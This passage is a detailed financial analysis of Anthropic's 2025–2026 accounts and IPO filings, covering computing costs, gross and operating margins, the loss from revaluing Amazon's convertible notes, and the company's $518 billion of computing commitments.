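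Slower growth leaves Anthropic less protected against the loss of a large customer. The five largest customers each provided about 4% of revenue, on average, in the third quarter of 2026. Earlier in the year, when the run rate was growing by about 33% a month, the company could have replaced that much revenue in less than a week. At the third quarter's pace of roughly 4.5% a month, replacing it would have taken about a month.

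### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic may also have to drop some customers. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Together, they provided at least as much revenue as an average top-five customer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), the company warned that stricter enforcement could affect its revenue and growth.

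Enforcement could remove more or less revenue than the estimate. The estimate covers only the customers Anthropic identified, and others may be breaking the rules undetected. But some of the money may have come from permitted use by customers who broke the rules elsewhere. Anthropic may also have closed some of these accounts already, in which case their loss is partly reflected in the third quarter's slower growth.

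## The operating loss and what computing costs

Anthropic's operating loss rose to $8.06 billion in 2025, 2.7 times the previous year's, but revenue grew faster, so the loss fell from $7.72 to $1.76 for every dollar of revenue.

Computing was the largest expense, at $7.33 billion. That was 58% of the $12.65 billion in operating expenses and about 1.6 times revenue, so Anthropic would have lost money even with no other expenses. Later disclosures support the leaked amount. Sacra gives computing costs of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025, and Tully reports that Anthropic earned $0.69 of revenue per dollar of computing in the fourth quarter. On revenue of about $2.04 billion, that ratio implies just under $3 billion of computing costs for the quarter, which brings the total for the year to about $7.3 billion.

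Most of the $5.3 billion of expenses other than computing fell in the second half of 2025. Nolan reports an operating loss of $2.1 billion for the first half, which implies that these other expenses were only about $1 billion in that period. They rose to about $4.4 billion in the second half. They include salaries, pay in shares and the cut that cloud marketplaces keep, but the published figures do not show which of these caused the increase.

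### Training models and serving customers

Anthropic uses computing for two main purposes. It trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and practice tasks through it and adjusting its internal settings after each batch. It also runs many smaller experiments to decide what to train next. Most of this spending comes before the model earns anything, and the amount does not depend on how many customers later use it.

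Serving customers means running the finished model to answer their requests. Each answer takes a little computing, so the cost rises with use. A programmer who leaves Claude Code working for an hour costs Anthropic far more than someone who asks the chat application one question.

In the accounts, serving paying customers belongs under "cost of revenue", the direct cost of delivering what the company sold. Training belongs under research and development. The division matters because gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, includes only the first of these. Herrera and Kahn report a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier, so the earlier figure must have been about $1.02 billion. The gross margins are:

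- First half of 2025: ($1.16 billion − $1.02 billion) ÷ $1.16 billion = about 12%
- First half of 2026: ($16.3 billion − $2.4 billion) ÷ $16.3 billion = about 85%

The later figure matches the headline of Palazzolo's article in The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. An 85% margin means Anthropic spent about 15 cents on direct costs for each dollar of sales.

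Computing cost about $8.9 billion in total over the same six months. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of that, assuming the whole cost of revenue was computing. At least $6.5 billion went on training, research and other uses. Herrera and Kahn report $9.7 billion of computing for research and development alone, but this cannot be right because it exceeds the total. Their figure is probably the entire research and development budget, including salaries.

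An 85% gross margin may make Claude look more profitable than it is, partly because it may exclude the cut that marketplaces keep. Anthropic counts the full price of marketplace sales as revenue, so it must record the cut as a cost, but companies can treat such payments as a selling expense and leave them out of cost of revenue. If Anthropic does this, and half its sales go through marketplaces that keep 20%, counting their cut as a direct cost would lower the gross margin to about 75%.

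Anthropic must also decide how to divide its computers between training models and serving customers, since the same machines can do both. Outsiders cannot check the division. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company does not publish how many tokens it processes for customers or what each one costs. They want the Securities and Exchange Commission to require these figures, as it requires oil producers to report their output and average cost per barrel. Token figures would also show how much of the jump from 12% to 85% came from models that are cheaper to run.

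Training is also a continuing cost of staying in business. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models no more than six months old, so it would soon have little to sell if it stopped training. A positive gross margin means that another sale brings in more than it costs to deliver, but all the sales together may still not pay for the next model.

### The first operating profit

Operating results include the cost of both kinds of computing. The table divides Anthropic's operating costs into computing and everything else. Its figures for the first two quarters of 2026 combine Sacra's totals with Tully's ratio of revenue to computing costs.

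| Period | Revenue | Computing | Other operating costs | Operating result | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.33 billion | $5.32 billion | −$8.06 billion | $0.63 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.0 billion | −$1.67 billion | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.0 billion | +$0.97 billion | $2.08 |
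| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $7.7 billion | −$0.57 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic made its first profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) traces the improvement to early 2025, when each dollar spent on computing brought in only about 40 cents of revenue. Computing costs almost quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but fell from about twice revenue to 55% of revenue.

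*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that revenue grew faster than the cost of computing capacity it had committed to in advance. Strauss and O'Reilly report that the company typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It would therefore have ordered much of the capacity it used in the second quarter of 2026 between late 2024 and mid-2025, when its quarterly sales were below $800 million. Demand then grew much faster than the supply it had arranged. Revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second, while computing costs rose 64%.

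Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic's computing commitments to an airline's aircraft leases. The airline's payments start when the planes arrive, and its profit depends on filling the seats at a good price. Anthropic had ordered computing capacity for much lower demand than it got, and by 2026 nearly all of that capacity was in use.

The same arithmetic hurts the company when sales fall. If second-quarter revenue had been 20% lower, at about $9.2 billion, and costs had stayed the same, computing would have taken 60% of revenue instead of 48%, and the $974 million profit would have become a loss of more than $1.3 billion. An 8.4% fall would have eliminated the profit. In practice, revenue could have fallen somewhat further before that happened, because Anthropic would have paid the marketplaces less on lower sales.

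Price cuts have the same effect, because Anthropic earns less from the same computing. Lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million in the third quarter, slightly more than the operating loss of $567 million. At the old prices, Anthropic would have roughly broken even if customers had used Claude just as much.

### Short-term computing and the third-quarter loss

Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and operating expenses by $6.9 billion. In its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic attributed the resulting loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, according to Rijo.

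Short-term capacity made up just over half of the quarter's computing bill. Anthropic says it "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. A company that needs computers immediately has to take what suppliers have left.

The cost of buying late is only the extra price of short-term capacity, because Anthropic would have had to pay something for the capacity anyway. It has not published the difference between short-term and long-term prices. The extra would be $2.5 billion if short-term capacity cost twice as much as long-term capacity, and about $1.7 billion if it cost 50% more. Even a 13% premium would account for the whole operating loss.

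Anthropic bought expensive extra capacity in the quarter when its growth slowed, so computing costs rose 77% while revenue rose 47%. Some of that capacity may have gone to training, in which case the benefit would come later, when Anthropic sells the new models. Growth picked up in October, but nobody outside the company knows how much the short-term capacity contributed.

Anthropic expects the problem to fade. Nolan reports that the company plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity through Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure. Short-term capacity is expensive partly because the buyer can stop paying for it soon. The switch would lower the price of each unit of computing, but it would also commit Anthropic to paying for years.

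The donation charge, which is unrelated to computing, arises because Anthropic matches employees' gifts to charity with its own shares. Anthropic pays no cash but records the value of the shares as an expense. Existing shareholders bear the cost because they then own a smaller part of the company. Without this charge, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion for the third quarter.

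The two items have different implications for later quarters. The donation charge depends on how much employees donate and on Anthropic's share price, and has little to do with the business of selling Claude. The computing premium came directly from that business. Anthropic had underestimated its computing needs a year or more earlier and had to buy the rest at a high price.

### Adjusted operating income

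Anthropic also reports adjusted operating income, which leaves out pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions. For the first half of 2026 the calculation is:

- Operating loss: −$0.69 billion
- Add back share pay and non-cash charitable contributions: about $2.31 billion
- Adjusted operating income: about $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue

The adjusted margin was −13% in the first quarter, 19% in the second and 15% in the third. The third-quarter adjusted profit was therefore about $2.5 billion, slightly more than in the second quarter. The excluded costs must then have been about $3.1 billion. The donation charge accounts for $2.0 billion of that, and the remaining $1.1 billion or so is presumably mostly share-based pay.

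There is a reasonable case for removing the donation charge, because it can swing widely from quarter to quarter and hides the trend in the rest of the business. The case for removing share pay is weaker, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares every year and would otherwise have to offer more cash or lose people to competitors. Issuing those shares also reduces existing investors' stakes in the company.

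Adjusted figures can also change before publication. In late October, Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gave an adjusted margin of 11% for the third quarter. A few days later, the margin in the amended filing was 15%. The difference amounts to almost $700 million, though the revenue figure hardly changed.

### Cash flow

In the first half of 2026, operating cash flow (the cash the business took in minus the cash it paid out to operate) was positive for the first time, at $3.9 billion, compared with −$1.5 billion a year earlier. According to Tully, Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-term assets, which left about $3.45 billion. By the end of September, operating cash flow for the year had reached $6.6 billion.

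A company can have positive cash flow despite an operating loss. Stock-based pay and donated shares reduce operating income without using cash. Cash flow can also rise when customers pay in advance or the company has not yet paid its own bills. Under US accounting rules, cash flow also includes interest, which operating income excludes.

Anthropic earned $2.4 billion in interest on its cash and investments in the first nine months of 2026, Strauss and O'Reilly report. Its adjusted operating income for the same months was about $4.2 billion. Together these come to about $6.6 billion, the same as operating cash flow. The match may be partly a coincidence, since other items also affect cash flow and may have cancelled out. But it suggests that more than a third of the cash came from investing shareholders' and lenders' money rather than from selling Claude.

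| Measure | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating result | −$0.69 billion | −$0.57 billion | −$1.26 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | +$1.6 billion | about +$2.5 billion | about +$4.2 billion |
| Operating cash flow | +$3.9 billion | about +$2.7 billion | +$6.6 billion |
| Net result | −$80.7 billion | −$23.3 billion | −$104.0 billion |

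The net losses are much larger because they include the rise in the value of financing that can convert into shares. The 2026 figures are unaudited, unlike those for 2025.

### The dispute over whether Anthropic is profitable

Claims that Anthropic was profitable circulated for months before anyone could check them. In June the newsletter Augment Pulse described a projected second-quarter profit of $559 million. It also described an objection from Ed Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of AI companies' finances, who argued that the profit relied on a favourable accounting of computing costs. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* that Anthropic had told investors its adjusted operating income for the quarter was positive.

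In *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, the technology blogger John Gruber (2026) attacked these claims two days after the first Reuters story on the leaked draft. He wrote that Anthropic was feeding the press stories of a profit that relied on accounting methods it would not define, and that it would not make such claims in writing. He argued that revenue was growing only because the company was "selling compute at a loss", and that its costs were growing even faster. He found it hard to see how Anthropic could break even while spending more than $100 billion a year if it lost a great deal of money with $13 billion of costs.

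Four weeks later, Anthropic answered the complaint about secrecy in its public filing, where it reported its second-quarter profit under standard accounting rules and said what its adjusted figure leaves out. The profit was $974 million, more than the projection Zitron had criticised. US rules allow public companies to publish adjusted figures if they also show how these differ from the standard ones, although Gruber thought Anthropic's methods would not be acceptable at a public company.

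Whether Gruber's claim about growth holds depends on whether growth is measured in dollars or percentages. In 2025 operating expenses rose by about $9.3 billion and revenue by only $4.2 billion, but revenue grew almost twelvefold while expenses nearly quadrupled. A company whose revenue grows faster in percentage terms can approach a profit even while its losses are increasing. In the first half of 2026 revenue also grew faster in dollars, rising $15.1 billion from a year earlier against $13.7 billion for expenses. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, however, expenses rose by more than revenue.

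Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including model training, against revenue of $16.3 billion. The claim that it sells computing at a loss does not fit these figures. It was closer to the truth in early 2025, when the gross margin was about 12%. Gruber had only the 2025 accounts, which were nine months old by then.

Zitron's objection is harder to settle. Moving costs between training and serving could raise the gross margin, but it could not create an operating profit, because operating expenses include both. To create one, Anthropic would have to record computing costs in a later period than it used the computers. The published figures don't show that it did so in the second quarter. The positive cash flow is some evidence that it didn't, though paying bills late would also raise cash flow.

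Mowshowitz disagreed with Gruber and wrote that "Anthropic is profitable", citing the first-half cash flow of $3.9 billion. This is true of cash and adjusted income, but on the standard operating measure Anthropic had made a profit in one quarter and a loss over the half-year. Five days after Mowshowitz wrote, the amended filing reported another loss. Anthropic warned in the public filing that "our costs will increase over time and our losses will continue".

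Gruber's question is about spending $100 billion a year in the future, so a good quarter in 2026 doesn't settle it. If Anthropic spent that much on computing and kept the third quarter's ratio of $1.72 of revenue per dollar of computing, its revenue would be $172 billion, about two and a half times the third quarter's annual rate. It would still make an operating loss if its other costs took the same share of revenue as they did that quarter.

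Anthropic is also changing how it obtains computing, which changes what its profits measure. Until recently it mostly bought cloud services and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly, and Strauss and O'Reilly explain that these leases are accounted for more like investments, with the cost spread over time. If they qualify as finance leases, which US rules treat much like equipment bought with a loan, most of each payment will count as debt repayment and won't reduce operating cash flow. Anthropic could then report stronger operating cash flow than before while paying its suppliers just as much.

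## The $34 billion charge behind the net loss

Anthropic's net loss of nearly $42 billion in 2025 consisted of its operating loss of $8.06 billion and about $34 billion from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares of the borrower. Anthropic's estimated value rose steeply during the year, so the shares it had promised to its lenders became worth far more, and it recorded the increase as a loss.

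Something similar probably happened on a smaller scale in 2024, when the net loss exceeded the operating loss by about $5.3 billion.

### How a rising valuation creates a loss

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and receives a note that converts into 2% of its shares. The company is worth $50 billion, so 2% of it is worth $1 billion. The company's value then triples to $150 billion, and 2% is now worth $3 billion. If the company reports the note at its current value, its debt grows from $1 billion to $3 billion and it records a $2 billion loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone any money.

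When the investor converts the note, the company cancels the $3 billion debt and issues the shares. It records no further loss, because it has already recorded the whole increase. It also records no gain, and the $2 billion stays in its accumulated losses. The table ignores interest.

| | At the start | After the value triples | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole company | $50 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion |
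| Note, recorded as debt | $1 billion | $3 billion | – |
| Investor's shares | – | – | $3 billion |
| Value left for other shareholders | $49 billion | $147 billion | $147 billion |
| Loss recorded at this step | – | $2 billion | none |

In the company's books, the loss first reduces shareholders' equity (assets minus debts) by $2 billion, and the conversion then increases it by $3 billion. The net increase of $1 billion is the cash the investor originally put in. If the company had instead sold the investor 2% of its shares for $1 billion at the start, its equity would have risen by the same amount and the other shareholders would also have ended up with $147 billion, but the company would not have reported a loss.

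With an ordinary loan, the company would still owe $1 billion and the other shareholders would have $149 billion. The $2 billion loss is therefore the cost to those shareholders of the right to convert.

### Why the notes are in the accounts at fair value

Companies usually record a loan at roughly the amount they borrowed plus any unpaid interest. Under US accounting rules, they record many convertible notes the same way, so a rise in the share price doesn't affect profit. There are two main exceptions.

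The first covers embedded derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, and the right to convert a note into shares can count as one. The company must sometimes account for this right separately from the loan, keeping the loan near its original amount and revaluing the right every quarter. The right is exempt if it meets certain tests, broadly for whether it is a simple claim on the company's own shares. Notes from start-ups often fail these tests because the number of shares depends on the price in a later funding round.

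The second exception is the fair value option. When a company issues a note, it can choose to report the whole note at fair value, an estimate of what the note would sell for on the date of the accounts. The company then does not have to split a complicated contract into parts, but it cannot reverse the choice later. Changes in fair value go through profit or loss, except for any part caused by a change in the company's own creditworthiness.

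According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic reports each of its notes as a whole at fair value. This suggests it used the fair value option, since splitting the notes would have kept the loan part recorded near its original amount.

Before the listing, Anthropic's shares had no market price, so valuing the notes required judgement. Amazon owned all the notes outstanding on 30 September 2026 and also had to value them. Its figure was $146.2 billion, and Anthropic's was $130.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors expected some difference, partly because a borrower accounts for its own credit risk when valuing its debt, but found no explanation for a gap of $15.7 billion. If Anthropic had used Amazon's figure, its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 could have been about 15% larger.

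### Amazon's notes

Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Some of them have since become preferred shares, a class of stock that start-ups commonly sell to investors. Notes with $6.2 billion of principal, the amount originally lent, were still outstanding when Anthropic went public. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, took their terms from the final prospectus:

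- They convert into 1,840,444,962 shares, at about $3.37 each.
- The shares are Class N stock, which has no votes.
- A cap of 12% on Amazon's ownership limits how many shares it can receive at any one time.

Class N stock's lack of votes does little to reduce its value. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it has the same economic rights as the Class A stock sold to the public and generally becomes Class A when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

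The charge is so large because the conversion price is low. Investors in the May 2026 funding round paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, more than 17 times as much as Amazon. Because the number of shares is fixed, each $1 increase in the share price adds about $1.84 billion to the value of the notes.

Google's investment had no such effect in 2026, at least not on the scale of Amazon's. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google held roughly 14% of Anthropic in "straight equity", meaning shares. A company does not normally revalue its own shares through profit or loss, so a rise in the value of Google's stake would produce no charge. Other investors may have held notes and converted them before September 2026, in which case part of the 2025 charge would relate to them.

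Anthropic has also agreed to issue new notes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the largest agreement, under which the chip company Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for rent on its equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter.

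None of these notes was outstanding at the end of September, so they did not contribute to the losses so far. They will incur interest, which at 9% would be about $3.8 billion in the first year if Anthropic used the full $42 billion. Unlike the revaluation of Amazon's notes, this interest would be money that Anthropic owed.

### Does the size make sense?

If the notes represent a fixed share of Anthropic, the charge for any period should be about that share of the rise in the company's value. The 2025 charge and the $72.4 billion charge for the first half of 2026 should then be similar percentages of the rise in value over their respective periods.

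Anthropic announced funding rounds that valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May 2026. Each valuation includes the cash raised in that round.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation near the start | $61.5 billion | $380 billion |
| Valuation near the end | $380 billion | $965 billion |
| Rise | $318.5 billion | $585 billion |
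| Charge | about $34 billion | $72.4 billion |
| Charge as a share of the rise | 10.7% | 12.4% |

Both percentages are close to the notes' actual share of the company. At $58.90 a share, a valuation of $965 billion implies about 16.4 billion shares, including those Anthropic had promised but not yet issued. Amazon's 1.84 billion shares would be 11.2% of that total.

The agreement is encouraging, but the method is crude. The March 2025 round came two months after the start of the accounting year, and the February 2026 round came six weeks after its end. Using the $183 billion valuation that Anthropic announced in September 2025 for the end of the year changes the percentages to 28% and 9%, which no longer match. That valuation is probably too low, because press reports of an investment by Microsoft and Nvidia that November put the company's value at about $350 billion. With $350 billion, both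 percentages come to 11.8%, but the inputs are too rough to read much into such a close match.

The $65 billion that investors put in during May also distorts the result, because it raised the value of the company without making each existing share more valuable. Excluding that money raises the percentage for the first half of 2026 to 13.9%. The number of notes also changed, since Amazon was still buying them in late 2025 and converted some in early 2026.

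The third quarter of 2026 is a better test because the share count and Anthropic's own valuation of the notes are both known. The charge for the first nine months was $94.3 billion, so the third quarter accounted for about $21.9 billion, or $11.90 for each of the 1.84 billion shares. Anthropic valued the notes at $70.91 a share at the end of September. Subtracting $11.90 implies a value of $59.01 at the end of June, 11 cents more than the $58.90 that investors had paid in the latest funding round.

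### The net losses of 2026

Nolan described Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 as one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Most of it came from the notes. The third quarter followed the same pattern, and AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) put the net loss for the first nine months at $104 billion.

| Period | Operating loss | Charge on the notes | Everything else | Net loss |
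|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $8.06 billion | about $34 billion | unclear because of rounding | nearly $42 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $0.69 billion | $72.4 billion | $7.7 billion | $80.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $0.57 billion | about $21.9 billion | about $0.8 billion | $23.3 billion |
| First nine months of 2026 | $1.26 billion | $94.3 billion | $8.4 billion | $104.0 billion |

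The notes account for about 90% of the nine-month loss. The "everything else" column is the net loss minus the operating loss and the charge. It includes $2.4 billion of interest that Anthropic earned in those nine months, so other losses must have come to about $10.8 billion.

Tax may explain some of this extra loss. So may changes in the value of rights to buy Anthropic's shares in the future, which can be recorded in profit or loss as they are for the notes. Amazon had an option to invest up to $5 billion more, and Google had one that it later used to buy $10 billion of shares at the listing. Nearly all of the extra loss fell in the first half of the year.

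The third-quarter charge came without a major funding round between July and September, but Anthropic's estimate of its own share value still rose by 20%. By the end of September it was preparing to go public. The $70.91 figure was just inside the range of $70 to $78 a share that it later gave investors, while Amazon's figure of $79.44 was above it.

OpenAI had a similar gap between its operating and net losses in 2025. It lost $20.92 billion on its operations and $60.4 billion overall, according to figures that Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (July 2026), Cape Fear Advisors attributed the difference of almost $40 billion to the revaluation of convertible and preferred instruments, and asked how large the equivalent charge would be in Anthropic's accounts. The gap was about 65% of OpenAI's net loss, compared with about 80% of Anthropic's that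 year, because OpenAI's operating loss was much bigger.

Cape Fear Advisors summarised the mechanism as "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge", which is true of the notes but not of its example, a $12.3 billion gain that Amazon reported for the first quarter of 2026. That gain came mainly from Amazon's preferred shares in Anthropic, on which Anthropic would not have recorded a matching loss.

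Amazon records its gains on the notes in other comprehensive income, which is separate from profit, until the notes convert. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes filing text showing that gains of about $3.3 billion and $4.5 billion entered Amazon's profit in two different periods after conversions. A reader therefore cannot work out Anthropic's charge from the profits that Amazon reports on its investment. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by about $50.5 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and none of that increase appears in the charge on the notes.

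### What happened to the notes at the listing

Companies often convert all their notes into shares when they go public, which ends this kind of charge. Anthropic converted only a small part of its notes. Amazon received about 293 million shares, or 16% of the shares it was owed, because the ownership cap blocked the rest. Amazon could have waived the cap but chose not to.

At the offering price of $83, the conversion moved about $24.3 billion from Anthropic's debts to its shareholders' equity. The notes for the other 1.55 billion shares became "rollover notes", worth about $128.5 billion at the same price. These convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic repays in cash any notes still outstanding at maturity.

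The charge can therefore recur, and the listing made another one likely. Anthropic had valued the notes at $70.91 a share at the end of September, so the offering price alone increased their value by about $22.3 billion. The full fourth-quarter charge also depends on the share price at the end of December, when Anthropic must revalue the remaining notes.

With 1.55 billion shares outstanding under the rollover notes, each $1 change in the share price moves the net result by about $1.55 billion. A 37-cent change moves it by as much as the third-quarter operating loss. A 10% rise from $83 would add almost $13 billion to the net loss.

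A falling share price would have the opposite effect. If the shares dropped by $10 over a quarter, Anthropic would record a gain of about $15.5 billion. That would probably be enough to produce a large net profit, and its best result ever, even though investors had lost money.

This could continue for years. Under a 12% cap, room for Amazon to convert more notes grows slowly as Anthropic issues new shares, by roughly 12 shares for every 100 issued. It grows faster if Amazon sells some of its existing stock. Amazon could also waive the cap. The remaining notes have about $5.2 billion of principal and convert into shares worth almost 25 times as much at the offering price. If the cash repayment at maturity covers only principal and interest, Amazon has good reason to sell stock or waive the cap before then.

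The listing made the charge easier to check. Anyone can now estimate the value of the notes by multiplying the remaining shares by the market price, without relying on Anthropic's or Amazon's figures.

### Is it a real loss?

Many commentators dismissed the charge. Mowshowitz put "loss" in quotation marks, explaining that Anthropic's stock had gone up and the notes were "already de facto converted". A PitchBook analyst made a similar point in EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026), contrasting the net loss with an operating loss of $693 million and positive cash flow.

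This is right as a judgement of how the business performed. The charge was large because investors thought Anthropic was doing well. It used no cash, and it would have been zero if Amazon had bought the same number of shares directly. Because the charge rises and falls with the company's success, a net loss that includes it is no use for judging whether selling Claude is profitable.

Mowshowitz calls the notes as good as converted, which is correct about Amazon's incentives, since nobody would choose repayment of a $3.37 loan over a share worth $83. It is less accurate about the accounts, because most of the notes were still debt after the listing and will keep affecting Anthropic's results.

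The charge also reflects value that went to Amazon instead of the other shareholders. Amazon lent $6.2 billion and received a claim worth $152.8 billion at the offering price. If Anthropic had raised the same money with an ordinary loan, it would owe $6.2 billion plus interest, and most of the remaining $146.6 billion would have belonged to its other shareholders. That is about $11 for each share they held after the offering.

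But Anthropic probably could never have gotten an ordinary loan on reasonable terms. It had $41 million of revenue in 2023, and few lenders would have risked billions on it for interest alone. Amazon risked losing its money, and in return it got the right to convert its loan into shares. The other shareholders also became much richer over the same period. They gave up part of a gain that Amazon's money had helped produce, rather than wealth they already had.

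The timing of the charge can also mislead. Anthropic gave Amazon its claim when it agreed to the terms of the notes, between 2023 and 2025. The losses in 2025 and 2026 reflect the claim's later rise in value, so they are poor evidence of whether managers made good decisions in those years.

The charge also doesn't cover the whole cost of raising money from investors. Google's shares dilute the other shareholders just as Amazon's notes do, but they produce no loss. Two companies could give investors the same percentage of their stock and report net results tens of billions of dollars apart because one used notes and the other used shares.

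*Warum Anthropic 80 Milliarden Dollar Verlust flott wegrechnet* ("Why Anthropic briskly explains away a loss of 80 billion dollars"), a more sceptical article in the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, linked the loss to the huge sums with which technology giants finance one another. Such financing is a reason to look closely at Anthropic's dealings with Amazon and Google, which are both suppliers and investors, but it does not by itself create a charge.

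The share count shows the effect on other shareholders more clearly than the net loss does. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic, which is above the 12% cap, presumably because the cap uses a wider share count. If all the rollover notes were converted, Amazon's stake would rise to 23.6%, and someone who owned 1% of the company after the listing would own about 0.9%.

An investor can reasonably ignore the charge when judging Anthropic's performance, but must then count Amazon's unissued shares when valuing the company. The 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering were worth about $1.10 trillion at $83 each. That figure excludes the rollover notes, which add $128.5 billion, or almost 12%, to the company's price.

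## The $518 billion of computing contracts

The $518 billion in the leaked draft is for future purchases, so it did not contribute to the 2025 losses. It is also not borrowed money. Some of the commitments included in the total are much more binding than others.

### Commitments, debts, leases and options

A customer generally owes nothing under a computing commitment if the supplier never builds the data centre. A borrower, by contrast, already has the lender's money and must repay it whatever the lender does next. Companies therefore record debts on the balance sheet but usually describe purchase commitments only in the notes to the accounts.

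A lease is a commitment until the supplier hands over the building or equipment, when it becomes a liability. Under US rules, the customer then records the present value of the remaining payments as a liability, and the right to use the leased item as an asset. Suppose a company leases chips for five annual payments of $100 million, the first due after a year. At an interest rate of 8%, it initially records a liability of about $399 million. A cloud contract with the same payments would normally create no such liability, because the company is buying a service and pays as it receives it.

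Much of Anthropic's total is for leases that have not started. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, put these leases at about $321.4 billion on 30 June 2026, with start dates between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic's recorded liabilities will therefore grow a great deal as they start, even if it signs nothing new.

An option to buy is the loosest arrangement, because the customer can take capacity on agreed terms but doesn't have to. A contract the customer can cancel at short notice is nearly as loose.

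### The six partners

The breakdown of the $518 billion comes from the second Reuters story, in the KSL copy.

| Partner | Amount | Period | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | about $161.2 billion | five years per lease | Only after a default |
| Google | at least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Must pay any shortfall |
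| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| xAI | up to $84.5 billion | through 2029 | Mostly 90 days' notice |
| AMD | more than $20 billion | – | – |
| Total | about $518.2 billion | | |

The first four rows add up to $413.7 billion, or 79.8% of the total. They must be the "about 80%" that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

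The $518 billion total combines minimum payments to Google and Amazon, the full maximum for xAI and an estimate for AMD, a chip company. Anthropic could therefore have spent less without breaking any contract, although Reuters reported that it expected to spend "at least" that much.

### How Anthropic could get out

Google's clause sets a minimum payment. If Anthropic bought only $90 billion of services by July 2033, it would owe another $21.1 billion for unused capacity. Amazon's contract has similar terms. According to Zinner, both contracts allow certain adjustments and exceptions, but Anthropic still owes the minimum if it uses less capacity than expected.

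Anthropic can leave any of the three big cloud contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach. The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. That option may prove useful. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, noted that Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the AI chips it rents from other companies would arrive later than planned. Nobody has reported whether the delay affects Anthropic's share of the capacity.

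The deal with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is much easier to leave. xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which disclosed the original terms in its IPO filing in May 2026. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the passage Willison quoted from that filing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.

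By October 2026 the maximum had grown from nearly $45 billion to $120.5 billion, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrived in December. Zinner found that the public filing bars either side from cancelling during initial periods that end in January and March 2027, a restriction the May reports did not mention. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as those periods ended, its payments would stop by the end of June. Paying the full price for the nine months from October 2026 would cost about $28 billion, less than a quarter of the maximum.

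SpaceX has the same right to leave. If it left, Anthropic would have three months to replace capacity that it normally orders 12 to 18 months ahead.

Two smaller suppliers, Lambda and Nscale, rent out AI chips and were not among the six partners in the leaked draft. Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda because Lambda missed a deadline for securing a lease, Patience wrote on the day of the listing. Up to $44.6 billion with Nscale depends on financing that Nscale had not yet found. Nscale may struggle to find it because the chipmaker Nvidia had just said that its support for such companies would be "disciplined and selective". If either contract fell through, Anthropic would save the money but have to find the computers elsewhere.

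### From $518 billion to $900 billion

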